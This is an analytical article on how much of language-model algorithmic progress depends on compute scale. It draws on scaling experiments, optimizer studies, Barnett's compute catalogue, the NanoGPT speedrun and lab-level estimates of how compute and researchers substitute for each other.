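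Gundlach and colleagues get a total gain of about 76-fold at this scale, even with generous allowances from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and a newer Transformer design. The estimate they set out to explain is 290 times larger.

### A lead that grows with compute

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 20.5 million and 29 million parameters. For each design they fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each amount of compute:

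L − 1.9 = A / C^α

Here 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, A is a constant for each design, and α determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows. The fitted α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer.

The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Setting the two curves equal shows that if the Transformer uses compute C, the LSTM needs a multiple of that compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore raises the multiple by a factor of about 2.4. At the compute of a typical notable model in 2017, the multiple would be about 77, close to the 60-fold gain that Ho and colleagues attribute to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

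Gundlach and colleagues treat the later improvements as scale-invariant because the Retro Transformer's α, 0.089, was close to the modern value. But even the small difference between the two values would double the gain if it persisted over a ten-million-fold increase in compute.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other scale-dependent change is in how to divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that puts most of any extra compute into a larger model. The "Chinchilla" rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, increases model size and training data about equally.

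Gundlach and colleagues did not train models to compare the rules. They took the Chinchilla formula for loss as correct and calculated how much compute a lab would waste by following Kaplan. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, the Kaplan rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, and a model that follows it could match the Kaplan one with 3.7 times less compute. Their equation gives these gains at other scales:

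| Compute (FLOP) | Gain from switching to Chinchilla |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6× |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2× |
| 10²² | 3.4× |
| 10²⁴ | 18× |

Nobody knows how many labs really followed Kaplan's rule, so the historical gain could be smaller. With that assumption, the reconstruction for 2023 looks like this:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
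| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else tested or assumed | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. A 6.5-fold gap to Ho and colleagues' estimate remains. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, Gundlach and colleagues think progress over the whole period may be only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the model chosen for comparison. If a lab trains the same kind of Transformer every year with steadily more compute, its algorithms appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with last year's Transformer. A lab that used ten times as much compute for experiments but kept its final runs the same size would get none of that apparent improvement.

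### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest Transformer in these experiments used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 compute figure is about 65,000 times larger, so the 352-fold gain assumes that a straight line continues for nearly five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the estimate is by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it, so their dominance is less sensitive to the extrapolation than the size of the total gain is.

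The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs can perform, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the LSTM's learning rate and checked that two layers did worse than one, but they admit that a thorough search for better settings could narrow the gap with Transformers or even change how it varies with compute.

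Gundlach and colleagues err in the other direction on mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. They assume that the design gives a constant twofold gain. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found, across more than 300 trained models, that the gain grows with compute and exceeds sevenfold for a model of 17.5 billion parameters. Using seven instead of two would raise the reconstructed total to nearly 12,000 and make almost all of it scale-dependent, although the sevenfold figure is based on designs from 2025, after the period in question.

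The biggest omission is data. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on one fixed dataset, so their results cannot show whether a better dataset would produce a more capable model. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* fills part of this gap by training seven model recipes, published from 2019 to 2025, on seven datasets from the same years and scoring the trained models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The article calls these gains mostly independent because adding a model effect and a data effect predicts the benchmark scores well. In compute terms, however, the gains overlap a lot. The article's joint estimate of 1.57-fold a year comes to about 15-fold over six years, compared with 44-fold if the separate gains multiplied.

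Gains from better data may also depend on scale, and could shrink as compute grows. Small models benefit from careful filtering because they have little capacity, while large ones can absorb lower-quality text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but did harm once compute was high enough. If better data produced much of past progress and its gains shrink with scale, the 88% share does not apply to progress as a whole.

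Gundlach and colleagues also stop at 2023 and leave out post-training (the stages after the main training run), where much of the later progress occurred.

### Benefiting from an innovation and recognising it

Scale-dependent innovations give a lab a reason to buy more experiment compute only if the lab needs large experiments to recognise them. A lab might need large training runs to benefit from these innovations but still be able to recognise them in small experiments.

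There is fairly good evidence that the benefits of algorithmic advances depend on compute, at least for network designs. A developer whose final run uses 10²⁴ FLOP gains far more from the Transformer than one limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP, even if both learn about it at the same time.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that an important innovation may be hard to recognize in small tests, where it can look modest or even harmful. Forethought makes the related argument that recognizing such an innovation takes less research taste when experiments are larger. A new idea has to beat a baseline that people have spent years tuning, and an idea that depends on scale has a larger advantage in a larger experiment. In 2026, for example, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM.

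Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments count against this argument to some extent. Their final runs took three days on eight V100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2017, and were enough to show the Transformer well ahead and improving faster. With hindsight, the researchers knew which design to test and had a modern recipe for it. But the most valuable innovation in their study was visible in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, if one compared slopes as well as single results.

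Sanderson and colleagues looked for innovations that fail small-scale tests. They sort advances into compute-independent, which help about equally at all scales, and compute-dependent, which help mainly at large scale. Based on published results, they classify the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and sparse attention (where each token draws on only some of the earlier ones) as compute-dependent. They classify rotary encoding and layer normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, as compute-independent. The compute-dependent advances tend to have larger gains, such as 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer compared with about 1.7-fold for rotary encoding.

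They then trained small versions of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps each:

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |

A lab that tested only the smaller model would have rejected sparse attention and multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs when generating text. Sanderson and colleagues warn against dismissing ideas this way. But neither method beat the baseline in the larger model either, and two model sizes, one about twice the other, cannot establish a trend. The combined gain from the "compute-independent" methods also fell by almost half.

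The reported gain for sparse attention in the larger model also appears inconsistent with its loss. The model reached a loss of 3.42, lower than the baseline's 3.54, which should give a gain above 1 under the paper's definition. These experiments support the idea that rankings can change with scale, but they are weak evidence about which innovations need large tests.

The Kaplan rule is a better example. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced its errors to small models, a parameter count that left out the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers), and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. The table of gains above also shows how a small test could mislead. The advantage of the Chinchilla rule falls from 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP to 1.1 at 10¹⁸ FLOP. A researcher who extended that line would expect switching to the Chinchilla rule to do harm at 10²² FLOP,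 but at that scale the switch saves more than two-thirds of the compute.

We can estimate how much extra compute improves predictions of an idea's gain at larger scale. Suppose a lab measures the gain at 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, with a random error of 5% each time, and extrapolates in a straight line on logarithmic scales to a final run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The typical error in the predicted gain is then about 28%. If the larger test uses 10²² FLOP instead, the error falls to about 12%, but the two tests together use roughly nine times as much compute. An idea that doubles efficiency would stand out in either case, but the first pair of tests would often miss one that improves it by 20%.

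Repeating the smaller pair of tests nine times would do even better, with an error of about 8%, as long as the trend is straight. So large experiments are most valuable when a trend might curve, which a lab can't rule out from small runs.

### Reinforcement learning

Methods for reinforcement learning change places as compute grows. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours comparing them, mostly on mathematics problems and a model with 8 billion parameters. They describe each method by an S-shaped curve:

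R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solves at the start. A is the ceiling on R, and B is the steepness of the curve. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.

Suppose two methods both start at 0.20 with B = 1.5. The quick method has a ceiling of 0.52 and reaches its midpoint after 1,000 chip-hours, while the slow one has a ceiling of 0.61 and reaches its midpoint after 3,000. The quick method leads 0.44 to 0.34 after 2,000 chip-hours, but the slow one leads 0.58 to 0.52 after 16,000. Khatri and colleagues saw this kind of reversal with larger batches and with longer answers, which both slowed early progress but raised the ceiling.

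They also found that a lab can often predict a reversal. They fitted the curves to the first 8,000 chip-hours of a run and correctly predicted the next 8,000. In their largest run, they used the first 50,000 chip-hours to predict the result at 100,000. This supports fitting curves instead of comparing scores at a single point, but extrapolating to twice the chip-hours is much easier than extrapolating across the five orders of magnitude in Gundlach and colleagues' study.

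The tests were also large. Khatri and colleagues got stable fits only when they left out roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours, and some methods became unstable after about 4,000, which a shorter test would have missed. They complain that without a reliable way to predict which methods will scale, progress depends on large experiments that most academics can't afford.

Model size also matters. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Forethought suspects that the gain from reinforcement learning depends on scale, partly because a model must solve some problems before it has any successes to learn from. However, it finds no study that cleanly measures the gain across scales.

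### Do optimizer gains shrink?

Researchers worry that gains from new optimizers in small models will disappear in large ones. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives after tuning each separately. The best alternatives, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. A fitted curve predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

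Much of the advantage that earlier papers reported for new optimizers came from poorly tuned baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made it twice as efficient, a gain as large as those claimed for many new optimizers. Small tuning errors matter this much because loss falls so slowly as compute increases. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute.

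Qiu and colleagues think the shrinking gains are mostly a tuning problem. They derived rules for adjusting the learning rate and weight decay (a gradual shrinking of the parameters) as models grow. With those rules, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the gain quickly vanished. In follow-up work, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) replaced weight decay with a fixed limit on the size of the parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, this version of Muon kept a 20–30% advantage, compared with about 10% for the ordinary version.

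Other recent results suggest that the gains need not shrink as compute grows. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found nearly identical scaling slopes for Muon and AdamW, with AdamW needing 1.55 times as much compute throughout. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found shrinking gains for Muon but growing ones for a new optimizer called ADANA. However, a gain per training step can disappear when measured by training time. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Muon kept its lead per step up to 15 billion parameters, but its steps took longer, and AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time.

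Good scaling rules can therefore replace some of a lab's compute-heavy tuning, but the lab needs larger runs to find out whether the rules hold. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), from NVIDIA, reports that Muon consistently beat AdamW in models with several billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens. This casts doubt on the earlier prediction that Muon would lose its lead at 7 billion parameters, although the amounts of data differed.

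Researchers without such resources may have to leave the question open. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found that better tuning of ordinary Muon removed more than 90% of a variant's apparent gain at the smallest of three scales. The small remaining gain grew with model size. The researchers had planned a larger test, with 51 million active parameters, but lacked the compute to run it.

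## How much compute past innovations needed

Researchers needed very little compute to discover many of the methods used in today's large models. The experiments in the original Transformer paper together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could repeat them all in under four hours.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, made this estimate and 35 similar ones to find out whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by restricting compute. The estimates cover pretraining methods used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier models in each family. They exclude methods that neither developer used, even famous ones.

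For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train every model in the original paper, including ablations. He also recorded hardware capacity, which is the combined speed of the chips in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). An H100 counts as about 1,000 TFLOP/s. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, mostly because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so a few training steps are enough to check them.

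Among the other 27, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. Hardware capacity across the catalogue grew 2.1-fold a year. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. They may have needed bigger experiments, or simply used the chips they had. Barnett's figures can't show which, because they measure the compute researchers used, not the minimum they needed.

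The largest training runs grew even faster, by a factor of four to five a year, so the experiments behind new published methods shrank relative to those runs by roughly 40–50% a year. This is evidence that researchers can discover methods without near-frontier experiments, though they may still need such experiments to find out whether a method works at scale.

The 36 entries used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, less than half of Beam's main training run. On H100s at 40% of peak speed and $2 an hour, that is about $2 million of chip time. OpenAI spent around $4.5 billion on experiment compute in 2024. Either papers are a poor guide to how much compute discovery takes, or labs use nearly all their experiment compute for something other than discovering methods like these, and probably both are true.

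### Half the list on eight chips

Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap on compute. About half used no more FLOP in development than GPT-2 used in training (roughly 1–2 × 10²¹), and about half used no more hardware than eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and adds that researchers under a cap could use less compute or run their chips for longer.

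Most of the innovations that fit under the GPT-2 cap are older. At least 15 of the 22 entries from before 2023 fit, compared with only three or four of the 14 from 2023 and 2024. If researchers found the ideas that needed little compute first, the overall figure of one-half overstates how many future innovations will fit. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation that needs a significant amount of compute will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and that the median hardware capacity will equal about 1,000 H100s. Even those figures are 10 to 100 times smaller than what labs used to train frontier models in 2025.

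The eight-chip result is weaker, because the hardware figure is missing for 13 of the 36 entries, including six of the seven that used the most compute. Of the 23 entries with a figure, 13 fit under the cap. Eight H100s at 40% of peak speed perform about 10²³ FLOP in a year, so any of the seven largest projects would have occupied all eight for a year or more.

### From first test to adoption

Three entries show how much the cost of an innovation can vary, and how the work continued after the first paper.

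| Innovation | First paper | Later work in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding | 2021: 9.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1,000 TFLOP/s | 2023: longer texts, 1.0 × 10²² FLOP |
| ZeRO | 2019: negligible FLOP, 50,000 TFLOP/s | 2023: PyTorch version, negligible FLOP, 80,000 TFLOP/s |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024: 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 2024: DeepSeek's own test, 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP |

Rotary encoding marks each token's place in the text by rotating some of the numbers that represent it. The first experiments on it would take eight H100s about eight hours. Two and a half years later, other researchers slowed the rotation so that models could handle longer texts, and used about 100 times as much compute to test the change. Llama 3 includes both the method and the change.

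ZeRO divides the data that training keeps in memory among many chips, so no chip has to hold a full copy. The results are mathematically the same as without ZeRO, so the researchers didn't have to train whole models to check the method. But they needed many chips at once, with a combined speed of about 50 H100s. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out this work, though a cap on total FLOP would not have affected it. Both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use ZeRO.

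Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens at each position instead of one. It needed the most compute of any entry, 4,000 times as much as rotary encoding and more than a tenth as much as Beam's main run. DeepSeek ran large tests of its own version for DeepSeek-V3 rather than relying on the published result. The company did the same with "fill-in-the-middle", which trains a model to complete a gap in a text. Its check used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, more than the 6.6 × 10²² in the paper that introduced the method.

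### What the papers leave out

Barnett counts only published experiments, so he misses failed attempts and early exploration. This changes the result less than one might expect, because the innovations in the catalogue vary so widely in how much compute they needed. If unreported work raised the compute for every entry tenfold, 14 or 15 of the 36 would still fit under the GPT-2 cap.

A bigger omission is the compute used to find out which ideas keep working at scale. The catalogue includes DeepSeek's checks because DeepSeek published them, but most labs do not publish theirs. Alex Paino made his remark about ideas that look good only at small scale in a public discussion of GPT-4.5. He led the machine-learning side of that project, according to *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training*. Timewell, a Japanese company that summarised the discussion, reports that OpenAI began large test runs about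 a year before the final run. Staff started from GPT-4's design, which they knew to be stable, and added new elements one at a time to see whether each still helped as the models grew.

Paino gave no failure rate, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose a small test takes 10²⁰ FLOP and a large one takes 10²³. One idea in ten passes the small test, and one in five of those passes the large one. To find one innovation that works, a lab has to run 50 small tests and five large ones on average, which take 5.05 × 10²³ FLOP in total. The large tests use 99% of this compute, and the successful idea's own small test uses 0.02%. A lab with only enough compute for the small tests would find the same idea, but it couldn't distinguish it from the four others that also passed.

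The catalogue also omits post-training and any methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret. Those labs run the largest experiments, so their methods may have needed more compute to develop. But developers tend to cite their own work, which may exaggerate how much the compute needed has risen over time. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 methods catalogued for DeepSeek-V3. All five date from 2024, and four are among the eight entries that needed the most compute.

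Barnett also gives every innovation equal weight, regardless of how much compute it saves. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule saved the most. The Chinchilla experiments took about 10²³ FLOP, roughly 2,600 times as much as those in the Transformer paper. A cap at GPT-2's compute would have allowed the Transformer, the more valuable of the two, but blocked the Chinchilla rule.

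### Racing to train a small model

Some public contests are close to a real version of Barnett's eight-chip experiment. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan started in 2024, competitors use eight H100s to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. They started from code by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that took 45 minutes. The record was down to about 3 minutes by January 2025 and 1.43 minutes by March 2026. The Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) gives a record of 1.23 minutes.

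Most of that speed-up came from ideas developed elsewhere. METR (2026) classified the 77 records set by March 2026, which together made training 31 times as fast. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest only 1.6. So the contest doesn't show that its 36 contributors could have made a 31-fold improvement from scratch on eight chips. New ideas became more common as the competitors caught up with published research, accounting for only one of the first 20 records but a third of the later ones.

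That one was Muon, the contest's most important contribution. An optimizer's update to a layer is a large grid of numbers in which a few directions usually dominate. Muon evens out the strength of the directions, which may help the network learn from the rarer ones too. In October 2024, training in the speedrun was 35% faster with Muon than with AdamW. Jordan and others then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to the level of the largest GPT-2. This took 80 H100-hours with Muon and 106 with AdamW. If the GPUs ran at 40% of peak speed, the two runs together used less than 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, well under the GPT-2 cap.

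At that point Jordan did not know whether Muon would work for models with more than 20 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of data, or how to spread its computation across a large cluster. The Chinese lab Moonshot answered much of this with Kimi K2. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), that model was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that the open frontier mixture-of-experts models released since 2025 with disclosed recipes use Muon as their main optimizer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using it for most of the network and AdamW for the rest.

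The idea for Muon needed very little compute, but adapting it to large models needed much more. Developers had to solve several problems to do it. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that under Muon, the scores that determine how much each token draws on the others tended to grow too large. Its developers scale down the relevant parameters whenever a score passes a threshold, whereas DeepSeek prevents the problem by normalising the values that go into the scores. The *Motif 3* team also had to divide Muon's calculations among chips without repeating work and move some of its data out of the chips' memory. In *Tune the Baseline First*, the best combination of learning rate and weight decay changed as the models grew.

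One later improvement to Muon came from mathematics. Muon evens out the directions only approximately, using a polynomial that chips can calculate quickly. Its inventors had settled for a polynomial that was good enough. Robert Gower of the Flatiron Institute recruited specialists in linear algebra, who worked out the best possible polynomial for each step. The record-setting entries now use their method, Polar Express. It directly saved only about one second of a run that then took more than two minutes, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

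### People, chips and the limits of the contest

In the speedrun, people's time costs far more than chips. METR (2026) estimated from interviews with two prolific contributors that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, worth $2,400 at $150 an hour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* adds that most of those hours went into ideas that did not work. At the current record speed and $2 per H100-hour, one training run costs about 33 cents, so $2,400 would pay for about 7,000 runs, though competitors must average many runs to confirm a small gain.

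Experiments that need little compute also change how people work. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* is a competitor's account of finding most of that 20% in spare time, without a job in AI. The competitor at first tried to predict whether an idea would work, but later found it better to test anything plausible immediately and learn from the result. A lab can't do that with experiments that take weeks and occupy thousands of chips, so research taste should matter more for those experiments.

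However, a large number of runs does not guarantee new ideas. The company Prime Intellect had AI agents make about 10,000 runs in a version of the contest. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they needed new human records to keep improving. When Prime Intellect repeated the experiment with newer models and no internet access, some did far better than others, but the company reports that none produced a fundamentally new method.

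Some of the speedrun's gains carry over to somewhat larger models. In January 2026, Karpathy could train a model that matched the largest GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests for about $73, while training GPT-2 itself cost roughly $43,000 in 2019. Willison (2026) quotes him as crediting many of the latest improvements to the speedrun. By August the cost had fallen to $48. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* attributes about a tenfold drop in cost to cheaper hardware. It also finds that the speedrun's gains are similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger in the smaller model.

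That is still far from a frontier model, and some of the tricks are unlikely to work on one. One competitor saved time by changing the number of certain adjustable values from 64 to 56, apparently because of how the chips read memory. The dataset is also fixed, so competitors cannot gain from better data. With data held constant, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that efficiency at this scale improved only 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, well below most estimates for language models as a whole. Competitors can also test a new idea within minutes, whereas METR points out that a lab may have to spend millions of dollars on training to see how a change to pretraining affects a frontier model.

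## Statistical estimates from lab-level data

The histories of single innovations show how much compute researchers used, but not whether more researchers could have made up for less compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses staffing and compute figures from four labs to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, between compute and researchers in two ways. One method gives 2.58, which would make them good substitutes, and the other gives roughly zero, which would make them strict complements.

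Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A lab that can easily use chips in place of people should respond by buying far more compute per employee. A lab that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change its mix. In the CES model, a lab that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost chooses

K/H = [γ/(1 − γ) · w/r]^σ

K is research compute, H is staff, w is an employee's pay, r is the price of a unit of compute and γ is the weight on compute. Taking logarithms gives the equation that Whitfill and Wu fit to the data:

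ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

σ is therefore the slope of a straight line. When pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by about σ%. Each lab has its own constant, so the fit compares a lab only with itself in other years.

This equation doesn't require data on algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure. However, the method works only if labs know how useful chips and people are and spend accordingly. Inferring elasticities from spending shares relies on the same assumption.

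### The data

The dataset covers DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The main regressions use 27 observations, each for one lab in one year, although the periods listed would give only 25.

| Quantity | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | PitchBook headcounts | Includes operations and product staff |
| Pay | DeepMind's accounts for 2014–2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–2018; job postings and salary websites for the rest | Assumes salary is always 40% of total pay |
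| Price of compute | Rental rates for the chips each lab probably used | The mix of chips is partly a guess |
| Training compute | Published estimates for notable models, added up by year | A year without a major model gets the previous year's figure |
| Research compute | One-third of training compute | Based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024 |

Many of these errors would be harmless if they stayed constant. For example, if a quarter of every lab's employees always worked in sales, the intercept would change but the slope would not. Errors that grow or shrink over the years distort the estimates.

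### Two estimates of σ

The first version uses research compute itself as the input. The second uses the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute, T. The equation then has an extra term:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) · ln T

If σ is low, a lab has to raise its compute per employee just to keep up with its growing models.

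Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods:

| Sample or method | σ with compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards, 16 observations | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024, 23 observations | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only, 11 observations | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
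| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. After allowing for uncertainty in the data, the main estimates have standard errors of 0.66 and 0.42, which give 95% ranges of roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for the first version and up to 0.7 for the second. With equal weights and balanced inputs, ten times as many near-frontier experiments would make research about 2.4 times as fast if σ were 0.7, the top of the second range, but no faster if σ were 0.

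The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar in every check, which is fair for the second version but overstates the similarity for the first. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of more than 0.6, too large to tell whether chips and researchers are substitutes or complements. The estimate with different compute prices is below 1, which makes them weak complements.

The "instrument" in the last row addresses the possibility that something else, such as researchers becoming more productive, raised both their pay and the compute they used. Whitfill and Wu replaced the labs' own pay with the part of it that local wages for skilled workers could predict, and the estimates barely changed. But local wages have also tended to rise over time, and in the near-frontier version the instrument's strength is 9.9, just below the rule-of-thumb threshold of 10.

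They are interested in σ because of the debate about a software intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, progress can accelerate without limit provided φ + λ exceeds 1, which they think is possible. (φ measures how existing knowledge affects the next discovery, and λ measures the penalty for parallel work.) If σ is below 1, φ alone would have to exceed 1. They find that implausible because a human staff of constant size could then produce an explosion too.

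### How the same figures support both answers

Suppose that in one year a lab's staff grows 2.5-fold, while the compute it uses for research and the compute it uses for final training runs each grow 4.5-fold. Suppose also that pay stays flat and the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.3. These round numbers are close to recent trends.

| Change over the year | Compute | Near-frontier experiments |
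|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 4.5× | 1× |
| Price of one unit | 0.77× | 3.5× |
| Total spending | 3.5× | 3.5× |
| Quantity per employee | 1.8× | 0.4× |
| Implied σ | 2.2 | 0.7 |

In both columns, the lab's spending on compute grows 3.5-fold and its spending on staff 2.5-fold, so compute takes a larger share of the budget. In the first column, this happens as compute gets cheaper, which is how a buyer responds when one input can replace the other. In the second, it happens even though compute has become 3.5 times as expensive, which suggests that the lab couldn't replace compute with staff.

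If compute's share of research spending had stayed the same, both columns would give σ = 1. So the disagreement depends on whether that share rose over the decade, and by how much. Nobody has good data on this, because the figures for research compute are mostly assumed.

### One-third of training compute

Whitfill and Wu set research compute at one-third of training compute for every lab and every year. Substituting K = T/3 into the formula for near-frontier experiments, E = x · K/T, gives

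E = x/3

Every lab therefore runs the same number of near-frontier experiments in 2024 as it did in 2014, by construction. If we make the same substitution in the second estimating equation and rearrange it, research compute disappears:

ln H = constant + σ · ln(rT/w)

The product rT is the cost of a frontier-sized run, so only the change in headcount as such runs became more expensive relative to employees remains to be explained. The estimate of σ should reflect how labs adjust their mix of experiments and staff. If a lab ran more near-frontier experiments because chips got cheaper, this dataset would not include them, and the estimate would be too low.

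The regression uses even less information than this equation implies. In the model, the coefficients on ln(w/r) and ln T must add up to 1, but Whitfill and Wu let the two vary separately and take σ from the first alone. That coefficient measures the response to relative prices with training compute held fixed, which also fixes research compute. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means only that headcount was about 0.1% higher for each 1% rise in the relative price of staff, which is hardly any response. The yearly example, in which the coefficients do add up to 1, gives a σ of 0.7 with the same assumption about experiments.

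The near-frontier regression also explains 98% of the variation in compute per employee, compared with 86% for the first version. This is less impressive than it looks because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute is one-third of training compute. They concede in a footnote that their near-frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" if this ratio has changed a lot, and the evidence on spending suggests that one-third was far too low to begin with. They take the ratio from OpenAI's reported 2024 costs of $1 billion for research and $3 billion for training, but they apply it to the compute of released models, whose final training runs cost only about $500 million by Epoch AI's estimate. That implies OpenAI spent about $160 million on research compute in 2024, when the actual figure was around $4.5 billion.

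A 28-fold error would not change either estimate if it were the same every year. Differences between labs would not change them either, because each lab has its own constant. Denain and Wu later found that the ratio does vary widely between companies. Changes in the ratio over time would affect the estimates, and at least one large change happened soon after the dataset ends. In 2025, OpenAI's R&D compute budget nearly doubled while its main final run probably shrank.

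We can vary the assumption in the yearly example to see how much depends on it:

| Near-frontier experiments a lab can run | σ with compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 30% a year | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Stay constant | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Rise 50% a year | 3.8 | 0.4 |

The conflict between the two versions almost disappears in the first row. A 30% yearly fall would compound to about a 35-fold fall over a decade, which may be implausibly large, although final runs were a very small part of labs' work in the mid-2010s. Smaller changes would still move both estimates by more than their published standard errors imply.

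### Other reasons to expect a σ nearer 1

Pay is another likely source of error. AI lab employees receive much of their pay in shares, and if those shares grew in value faster than salaries rose, the data understate the growth in staff costs. If total pay rose 30% a year instead of staying flat, the two values of σ in the example would be 1.1 and 0.9.

Better algorithms have a similar effect on the first version. If a lab's methods become three times as efficient in a year, the lab can do three times as much useful experimenting with each unit of compute, so the price of effective compute falls much faster than the price of chips. Accounting for this lowers the first version's estimate from 2.2 to 1.2. The near-frontier estimate does not change, because the efficiency gains cancel out in that version.

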